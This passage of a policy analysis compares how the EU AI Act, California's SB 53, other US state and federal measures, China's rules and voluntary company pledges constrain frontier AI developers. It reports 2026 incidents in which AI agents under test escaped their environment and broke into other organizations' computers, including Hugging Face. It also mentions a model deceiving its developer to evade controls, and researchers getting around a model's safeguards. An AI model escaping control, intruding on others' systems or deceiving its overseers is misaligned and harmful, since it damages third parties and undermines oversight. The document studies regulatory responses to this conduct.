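The list has shrunk slightly from the initial 26 companies reported in Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). It does not include the best-known Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

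Meta's refusal to sign the Code matters less than it would under a purely voluntary scheme, because the company still has to obey the Act. Meta gives up a convenient way to prove compliance and may face more questions. The Code is therefore more like INPO's inspections of nuclear plants, which a regulator could back up, than like Responsible Care.

### From a request for information to a fine

The AI Office, a part of the Commission, handles enforcement against providers. The Commission's online edition of the Act sets out its powers in *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*:

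| Step | What the Commission can do | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Ask for documents and answers by a deadline | It needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluation | Examine the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can include source code | The answers are insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk |
| Corrective measures | Tell the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a risk | For risk reduction, an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern |
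| Restriction | Limit the model's availability in the EU, or have the provider withdraw or recall it | The step is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

The Commission doesn't have to go through every step before fining a company. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists giving false or incomplete answers, refusing access to a model and ignoring a corrective measure among the grounds for a fine, so a company could be fined over the first request. If the company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it for failing to respond, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner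 responsible for technology.

A case can also end in an agreement. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model then offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that promise binding and close the case. This resembles the pledges that Han and colleagues simulated, in which a team chose its own commitment but accepted a penalty for breaking it. The provider has less choice under the Act, though, because the Commission can impose measures if the provider offers nothing.

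Detection depends heavily on what companies report. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their summer 2026 incidents before making them public, according to officials in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. But OpenAI did not file a report the Act required about an earlier incident in May, according to Soares. The AI Office also has other sources. Company staff can report violations through a confidential whistleblower tool, companies that build on a model can complain about its provider, and a panel of 60 independent experts can alert the Office to systemic risks.

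The Office had about 125 employees in October 2026, according to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks that is far too few. Evaluating a frontier model takes people who can examine it at least as skilfully as its makers, and the makers can usually pay them more.

### What the maximum fine is worth

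For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the largest possible fine is 3% of that, or $600 million, which equals about 11 days' revenue. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with yearly revenue below €500 million, because 3% of their revenue would be less than €15 million.

The maximum fine depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, which favours companies that are growing quickly. If the company's revenue triples to $60 billion before the Commission decides, the maximum is still $600 million, which is less than four days' revenue at the new rate.

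If the company puts the chance of a maximum fine at 25%, the legal penalty adds only $150 million to the expected cost of a breach. A breach that brings in more than that would be profitable, unless the company also expected to lose customers or expected its rivals to stop holding back. Having the leading model for a few months could easily be worth more than $150 million.

Restricting the model could cost far more than the fine. Suppose the same company earns 20% of its revenue in the EU (an invented share), or about $11 million a day. A restriction that stopped all those sales would cost it more revenue than the maximum fine after 55 days, and $4 billion in a year. The loss in profit would be smaller, because the company would no longer pay to serve those users and could keep selling older models. Even so, a long restriction is probably the threat a large developer takes most seriously.

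### More than five years from proposal to enforcement

The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. The proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. The main dates for these models are:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Providers' duties begin for new models |
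| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can investigate and fine providers |
| Late August 2026 | The first formal requests for information go out |
| October 2026 | The Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents |
| 24 November 2026 | The Commission receives their replies |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |

Sources disagree on the date of the AI Office's first requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, and he may have seen the letters, since he is a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Virkkunen had told Euractiv about the requests by 26 August. The later date, a Saturday, may come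 from her LinkedIn post about the requests, which she made that weekend according to Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026).

Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Euractiv applies that figure to the companies asked about copyright and training data, and reports that a smaller, unnamed group had to answer questions about safety and security. Some companies probably received both sets of questions, since Mätzler describes the safety questions as additional ones for providers of systemic-risk models.

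The October requests concerned incidents in which AI agents being tested had broken into other organizations' computers. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic had since changed their risk assessments, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

No formal investigation had begun by October, though some news outlets were already describing this as an investigation. On 4 December Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or possibly in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

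The Act was slow to arrive, but the Commission sent its first requests only 22 days after gaining its powers. Action on the summer's incidents has been slower. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed them in July, and formal questions followed about three months later. A formal probe would start five or six months after the disclosures, long enough for a developer to train and release a new model.

### Does the Act cover a model still in testing?

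The models in these incidents were still in testing, so OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the Act did not apply. The Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, as IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals, explains in *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. Four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, have warned that current rules do not cover the research, testing or development phase and leave Europeans unprotected.

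The Commission disagrees, but its officials have described the Act's reach in different ways. In September it told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", beginning with its large pre-training run. In October an official gave a narrower answer, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them if a model got out of its test environment and affected the EU market.

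Suppose a developer in California is testing an unreleased model, and the model breaks into a company's computers in Lyon. On the lawmakers' reading, the developer has no duty under this part of the Act. On the official's reading, the Act applies once the model escapes, so the Commission can act afterwards but can't require precautions beforehand. If the duties begin with training, the developer should have assessed the risk of an escape before the test started, and the Commission could fine it for not doing so.

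The text offers some support to each side. Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces the duty to reduce systemic risks, which includes risks from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception to the Act that can apply when a company builds a model into its own systems and uses it purely for internal purposes, but the exception does not cover models with systemic risk.

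But Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when a company places a product on the market. Such a law is a poor fit for a model that never reaches the market.

On one reading that reconciles the provisions, a developer must manage risks throughout the life of any model it eventually sells in the EU. This would give the Commission grounds to act over a tested model that later goes on sale, but not over a model that a developer keeps for its own use outside Europe, perhaps to speed up its research. The EU's courts will probably have to settle the question if the Commission imposes a fine.

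Even if the Act applies, some of its penalties work poorly in these cases. Taking an unreleased model off the European market achieves nothing. Harshvardhan Pandit, who studies AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a company can say it has shut down the model and moved to another. He suggests that regulators spell out which precautions they could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has fixed the problem. A fine would still work, because the maximum depends on the company's total turnover, not on sales of the model.

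Victims could instead try to sue, but under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can defend itself by arguing that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether an AI company should be able to use this defence without showing what it did to prevent the escape. The EU shelved plans for separate AI liability rules that would have made such claims easier for victims.

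### How the Act reaches foreign companies

The Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An American or Chinese developer can therefore avoid the Act by staying out of the EU market, but it would lose its customers there to rivals that stay.

The company in the earlier example has $20 billion in revenue, a fifth of it from the EU. If it keeps half of that European revenue after the cost of serving those users, leaving would cost it $2 billion a year. Leaving would make sense only if the Act cost it more than that, which seems unlikely because the Act's duties are mostly testing, documentation and security. If the company earned only 1% of its revenue in the EU, leaving would cost $100 million a year, and a strict enough interpretation of the Act might drive it out.

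Delaying a release in Europe costs a developer less than leaving the market. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a year from European users. Launching it there three months late would cost $250 million in revenue, and the company could meanwhile sell it everywhere else. The Act may therefore delay Europeans' access to new models more than it slows the race between developers. Many developers will still prefer one safety process for all their markets, since running a separate one for Europe also costs money. In that case, the Act improves safety for people elsewhere too.

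The EU's power to deny companies access to its market also has political limits. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of American export control orders, according to The New Indian Express, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. Without the American government's cooperation, the AI Office may be unable to examine a model it is concerned about. And the EU cannot use the loss of market access to put pressure on a government laboratory abroad or a company that sells nothing in Europe.

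### Complaints from industry and from Washington

Companies have complained that the EU's digital rules are too burdensome, and many pressed the Commission to postpone enforcement. In July 2025 the Commission refused, IAPP reported. It later gained its powers over general-purpose models on schedule, although the rules for high-risk uses were delayed. If the Act burdens small European firms more than rich American ones, it could strengthen the companies that already lead.

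The Act's design partly addresses this complaint. Its most demanding duties apply only to models with systemic risk, and few European companies make those. A small developer mainly has to document its model, comply with copyright law and summarise its training data, and the Code offers a standard form for the documentation. Several smaller European developers have signed the Code, including Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Virkkunen argues that the Act also gives companies legal certainty. That argument is weaker on testing, because Commission officials have given inconsistent accounts of what the Act covers.

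President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate competition law, he said the bloc was "robbing" American companies and would pay "a very big price". His administration also accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code. Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only part of it, which suggests that the companies had a choice, although those that signed did so under the threat of closer scrutiny.

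The rules apply to companies of any nationality, and the August requests went to companies on three continents. But most frontier developers are American, so serious enforcement will fall mainly on American companies even if the Commission treats everyone equally. The first two formal probes, if they open as planned, will concern American firms.

European dependence on American technology may make the Commission reluctant to use its strongest powers. AFP reported in The New Indian Express that an unnamed EU official admitted the bloc may hesitate to use them fully against American firms. Before August, researchers and campaign groups had urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

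Alalawi and colleagues found in their simulations that regulators stop enforcing rules when enforcement costs them too much. If the Commission enforces the Act, the EU could face American tariffs or lose access to American software. If a developer expects pressure from Washington to cut the chance of a maximum fine to 10%, the $600 million penalty in the earlier example becomes an expected loss of $60 million, or about one day's revenue.

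## Laws in the United States and China

Most frontier developers are American, so the United States can regulate them without facing the trade threats that may hold back the European Commission. But Congress has passed no law on the safety of their models. The binding rules so far come from the states, beginning with California. China's rules for AI developers deal mostly with the content that chatbots produce.

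### How California got its law

California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, SB 1047, which would have required safety tests of some models before release. OpenAI and other large technology companies fought it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He said he vetoed it because a law covering only the largest and most expensive models might make the public feel safer than it was, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

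State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, tried again with a milder bill, SB 53. Plural Policy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) dates the bill's introduction to 7 January 2025 and Newsom's signature to 29 September. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, less than a year after Wiener introduced it and just under two years after he introduced SB 1047. The EU took more than four years to go from its first proposal to the first duties for makers of general-purpose models.

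Concessions helped SB 53 pass. An analysis by the California State Assembly lists several, including a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Lawmakers also dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections and made companies' risk assessments of internal models confidential. They narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, a change that mattered within months.

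### What SB 53 requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the text of the Act. The Act defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning, which is ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which have trained or begun training such a model and had more than $500 million in revenue, counting affiliates, in the previous calendar year. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing could therefore train an equally powerful model with few duties and no risk of the Act's fines.

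A large frontier developer has four main duties:

| Duty | Timing | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | Review every year, explain major changes within 30 days | The public |
| Publish a report on each new model, with a summary of its risk assessments | At or before release | The public |
| Summarize any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
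| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority if urgent |

The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a crime such as a cyberattack without real human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. Each developer sets its own thresholds and chooses its own safeguards, as the Act doesn't say how much of this risk is acceptable.

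SB 53 requires a developer's framework to address risks from using models internally as well as from releasing them. Outsiders can rarely see internal use, so detecting problems depends partly on employees. The Act bars developers from punishing employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. An employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that the report contributed to it. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's older whistleblower law.

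### Company policies as legal duties

Large developers published safety frameworks before SB 53, but no statute required them to comply. Now a company that departs from its own framework is breaking the law. But a Californian developer loses little by writing an undemanding framework, whereas in the simulations by Han and colleagues, a team that declined to pledge lost the benefit of its rival's restraint.

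The first public dispute over California's AI safety law came in February 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. A watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that the framework required safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging research for models with that rating, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI said the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for this ability. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

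The dispute points to a problem with enforcing rules that companies write for themselves. A precise promise is easy to break, but a company can argue that it complied if its promise was vague. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the Act's floor low because it mostly requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it.

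The penalty for breaking the plan is also small. It is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 26 minutes, and even 100 violations at the maximum would cost it less than two days' revenue. The EU could fine the same company $600 million. If the legal penalty were the only expected loss, a developer would skip a promised test whenever skipping it brought in more than $1 million, which a successful new model could earn in well under a day.

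SB 53 probably influences companies more through publicity than through fines. It gives journalists, employees and watchdogs a written standard to hold a company to, and it prohibits false statements about compliance unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published its framework. In the compliance condition, the Act adds little to F but raises the chance of a reputational penalty.

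### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to KQED, California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report this because reportable incidents generally have to kill or injure someone or cause a catastrophe. The state might have learned of the attack through SB 53 if lawmakers had not narrowed the definition of a reportable incident the year before.

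One type of incident must be reported even if it causes no harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit such deception. KQED reads the exception as covering OpenAI's test. That reading is debatable, because the test was meant to measure hacking, not deception. Even if the exception did not apply, California would have had to show both the deception and the added risk.

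OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53 to models in training and testing, The Next Web reports. The legislature was then in the last days of its session. Newsom signed two related laws in September, but they regulate AI auditors and don't require developers to hire them, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. He also asked a group of experts how to strengthen the existing laws.

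California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, relied on older laws. He announced an investigation of the attack in September and later issued a subpoena for information about other incidents, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI, claiming that it had created a public nuisance and violated the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

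If Bonta wins, the consequences could be far more serious than SB 53's fines. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The suit came about four months after the company disclosed the attack, but a judgment could take years. Bonta's office also complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A regulator with the right to inspect a developer would depend less on such answers.

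### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and signed its final version in March 2026. It takes effect in January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the act requires the same frameworks and model reports as SB 53 and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk. But developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

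The RAISE Act also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services with power to write further rules. A large developer must file a statement with the department before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must help pay for the oversight, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. A permanent office with its own funding could build expertise and adjust the rules as models change. As in California, the final fines are lower than those first proposed. The original bill allowed up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, IAPP reports. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* gives the final figures as $1 million and $3 million.

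Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first American law to make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The auditor must check each year whether the company complies with the Act. This duty begins only in January 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect, and the fines match New York's (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The Responsible Care scheme for chemical companies had no such outside check in its first decade. But an audit of compliance is most useful when the rules are demanding, and an auditor who wants the developer's business next year has some reason to be lenient.

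Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect created a national framework. This seems right for reporting and transparency, since a large developer is unlikely to give up customers in all three states or write a separate safety plan for each.

### What the federal government can do now

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order on the security of advanced AI. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the order directed agencies to set up a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize compulsory licensing or approval. The accord that Trump and six technology companies signed in September is also voluntary.

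In June 2026 the government also used a much stronger power, export controls. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 that let the model find security flaws in software and show how to exploit them. In response, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The department lifted the controls later that month.

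An export rule took two leading models off the market faster than any AI safety law has acted. But export law was not written to make models safe, and it gives developers no standard to meet in advance. It also does not directly restrict how a company's American staff use a model internally.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of both parties have proposed binding federal rules. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describe two of the main bills, and MeriTalk describes a third:

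| Bill | Trigger | Federal power | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | Suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use | Loses some or all use of the model while the order lasts |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An emergency such as loss of control, outside structured testing | The Department of Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown | Up to $2 million a day for lacking an off switch, and $20 million a day for defying an order |
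| American AI Security Act | First release of a covered model, or release after major changes | The National Security Agency (NSA) reviews the model for 30 days, or 60 if it extends the review | A delay, and generally no release until the developer follows the NSA's recommendations |

The FRONTIER Act has the widest coverage of the three, because an emergency order could stop a company from training a model or using it internally. It would also require incident reports and independent audits. The usefulness of emergency orders would depend largely on whether the Commerce Secretary could recognize an imminent catastrophe in time and was willing to act.

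Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have covered that attack. It exempts incidents in structured testing from its reporting requirement and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. Its fines may also be too small to deter large developers. A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in about $55 million a day. If most of that came from the model it was ordered to shut down, it could defy the order and still take in more than the fine. A court order or the threat of prosecution would probably have to back up the fine.

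The American AI Security Act would delay every covered developer by a similar amount, so it would do little to change their ranking within the United States. A company could keep training its next model during the review. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This rule would protect companies from endless delay, but it would make the NSA's staffing nearly as important as its legal powers.

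Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go further by banning superintelligence and by pausing advanced AI development until a new federal agency is in place. Two more bills would let victims sue over break-ins by AI agents.

### The fight over preemption

Preemption occurs when a federal law displaces state laws on the same matter. The federal law may set a ceiling, which stops states from setting stricter rules, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident. New York's 72-hour rule would survive if the federal deadline were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

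The Trump administration has been trying to restrain state AI regulation without waiting for Congress. An order Trump signed in 2025 relies on federal lawsuits against state AI laws and threats to reduce federal broadband funding, IAPP reports. The order can't repeal state laws by itself. New York and Illinois both went ahead with regulation, and California Attorney General Rob Bonta has opposed each federal attempt to block it at the state level.

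Supporters of preemption say that companies should not have to follow 50 different sets of rules. Law firms disagree about how serious the problem is for frontier developers. Levi and colleagues call the state laws an emerging patchwork, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model, because Illinois closely follows the definitions and thresholds in the other two states' laws. The differences so far are mostly in deadlines and audits, and a company could comply with all three laws by following the strictest version of each requirement.

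As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed a version that would keep the more protective state laws. Her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the change by the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

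A federal ceiling could be an improvement if it came with strong powers, such as the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders. A ceiling with weak duties would leave developers less constrained than they are now and stop states from trying out stricter rules. OpenAI favours a middle route it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that later become the national standard. SB 53 partly allows for this, because it does not apply where federal law overrides it and it lets the state accept equivalent federal incident reports.

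### What the November 2026 elections changed

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Democrats take control in January 2027. In an exit poll that Crowell & Moring cites, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in the House.

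The new majority can hold hearings, demand documents from companies and decide which bills reach a vote, but it can't make law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to join the Democrats. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each house, which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every Democrat voted in favour. A bill is therefore much more likely to become law if Trump is willing to sign it.

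The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported no clear consensus in early December on what a final law should contain, and preemption remained unsettled. The elections may have a quicker effect in the states, where Democrats took full control of six more governments and won several attorney general offices, including Texas's. The new attorneys general could bring suits like Bonta's without any new statute.

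### Would binding rules hand China the lead?

Trump regards AI as essential to global competition and to the American stock market, and has resisted measures that might hinder the industry. The reasoning is a national version of the prisoner's dilemma. An American law slows only the developers it can reach, so Chinese companies catch up if China does not adopt similar rules. The world might then get the same dangerous systems from developers whom Americans have less influence over.

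The strength of this objection depends on what a rule delays. If American developers lead by six months and a rule adds two months to the development of each generation of models, the lead is gone after three generations. A two-month review before release has a much smaller effect, because the developer can use the finished model internally and train the next one during the review. The developer does lose sales, which could eventually reduce its research budget. Publishing a framework or reporting an incident takes a few staff and hardly any development time.

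Some rules could protect a lead. A stolen model would erase a lead at once, and SB 53 requires each large developer's framework to explain how the company secures unreleased models against theft. The objection is strongest against proposals such as a pause on advanced development, and it gives little reason to oppose the laws that states have passed so far.

Competition among American companies is the first argument for binding law. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web did not believe xAI would ever slow down voluntarily, and thought only the leading companies were in a position to do so. A law can require the same precaution of every company, so that none falls behind by taking it. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, says private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review.

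But for burdensome precautions such as long pauses, the United States would also need either Chinese restraint or a way to slow Chinese developers.

### Chip export controls

Export controls are the main American attempt to do the latter. They are domestic law, but they also apply abroad. Companies need a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, including many that foreign factories make with American technology. The Commerce Department can also put a foreign company on its Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to sell it controlled goods.

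The policy has been inconsistent. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD to buyers in China. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted its H200 shipments there. If the chips were about as fast as H100s, 10,000 of them could reach SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about four months. The approvals covered enough chips for about 88 groups of that size. Approving sales on that scale is hard to reconcile with the view that a reporting duty for American companies would endanger their lead.

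Enforcement also has gaps. Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in data centres outside China until the Commerce Department issued a rule against this in November 2026. The department also spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre company, on suspicion of smuggling chips. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, but the Commerce Department did not add the company to the Entity List until about a year later.

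The controls also lack an exemption like the Montreal Protocol's, which covered countries outside the treaty that met its limits. A Chinese developer can't earn access to American chips by being careful. The controls may slow Chinese AI and so make it easier for American companies to take precautions, but they give Chinese companies no added reason to do the same. A treaty could give them one by offering chips in return for verified restraint.

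### What China requires of its developers

China's main rules for chatbots and similar products are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published a draft in April 2023, and the final rules took effect that August. The process took four months, far less time than in California or the EU, partly because the agency did not need a vote in a legislature.

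The Measures apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. These companies must use lawful training data, protect personal information and prevent banned content, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. If a service could sway public opinion or mobilize people, its provider must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, these two requirements work much like a licence to launch, which no American law requires for a chatbot. The authorities can order a company that refuses to correct a violation to suspend its service.

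Chinese developers therefore also face delays before release, which weakens the claim that regulation would burden only Americans. But the Measures set no compute threshold and do not require developers to test whether a model could help make weapons or escape control. They also exclude research and internal use, as long as the company does not offer the product to the public, so they would not cover a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

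Other Chinese documents do address catastrophic risk, though in weaker terms. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee issued in 2024 and revised in 2025, discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI for weapons, but it is guidance, and companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, call for better monitoring and assessment of AI risks but don't give developers specific tests to pass. The government has a great deal of informal power over Chinese companies, so it could still stop a dangerous project quickly. But American developers would have no reliable way of knowing that it had stopped one, so this power gives them little reason to slow down.

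## Voluntary pledges by AI companies, from 2023 to the White House accord

A pledge is a public promise that a company makes without being required to by statute or treaty. Companies can make one in weeks, whereas most of the laws above took years. A company that breaks its pledge usually pays no fine, but critics can compare its conduct with what it promised instead of having to argue about what a careful company would have done.

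In the compliance condition, a pledge mainly raises *p*₂, the chance of a reputational penalty, by an amount that depends on the pledge's wording. To use invented figures, suppose a developer would lose $2 billion in business if outsiders showed that it had broken its word. If it promised only to test its models thoroughly, the chance that anyone could prove a breach might be 2%, for an expected loss of $40 million. If it promised to publish the results of a particular test before each release, anyone could check whether it had done so, and the chance might be 50%, for an expected loss of $1 billion. A company that wants credit for a pledge without being constrained by it therefore has a good reason to keep the wording vague.

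### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration, which gave nobody the job of checking whether they kept them. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised, for example, to have testers look for dangerous abilities in their models, to share information about risks, and to report publicly on what their models can and can't do. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model.

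In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked whether 16 companies had kept their commitments. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers separately scored every company on each question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the others with the rest of the team.

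| Company | Share of the 30 points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% each |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% each |
| Six others | 37–43% |
| Apple | 13% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% |

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but the company scores it describes fit 17%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. Every company reported what its models can do, which also helps sell those models.

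A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. The company may still have kept its promise, since most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The scores can also be too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

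The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the practices of the first group already fitted the commitments better. If so, the scores partly reflect what companies would have done anyway. Unlike King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care, this study didn't compare signatories with companies outside the scheme, so it can't show whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour.

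### The Seoul commitments

Some companies went further and wrote their own safety policies, which tie precautions to how dangerous a model is. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months.

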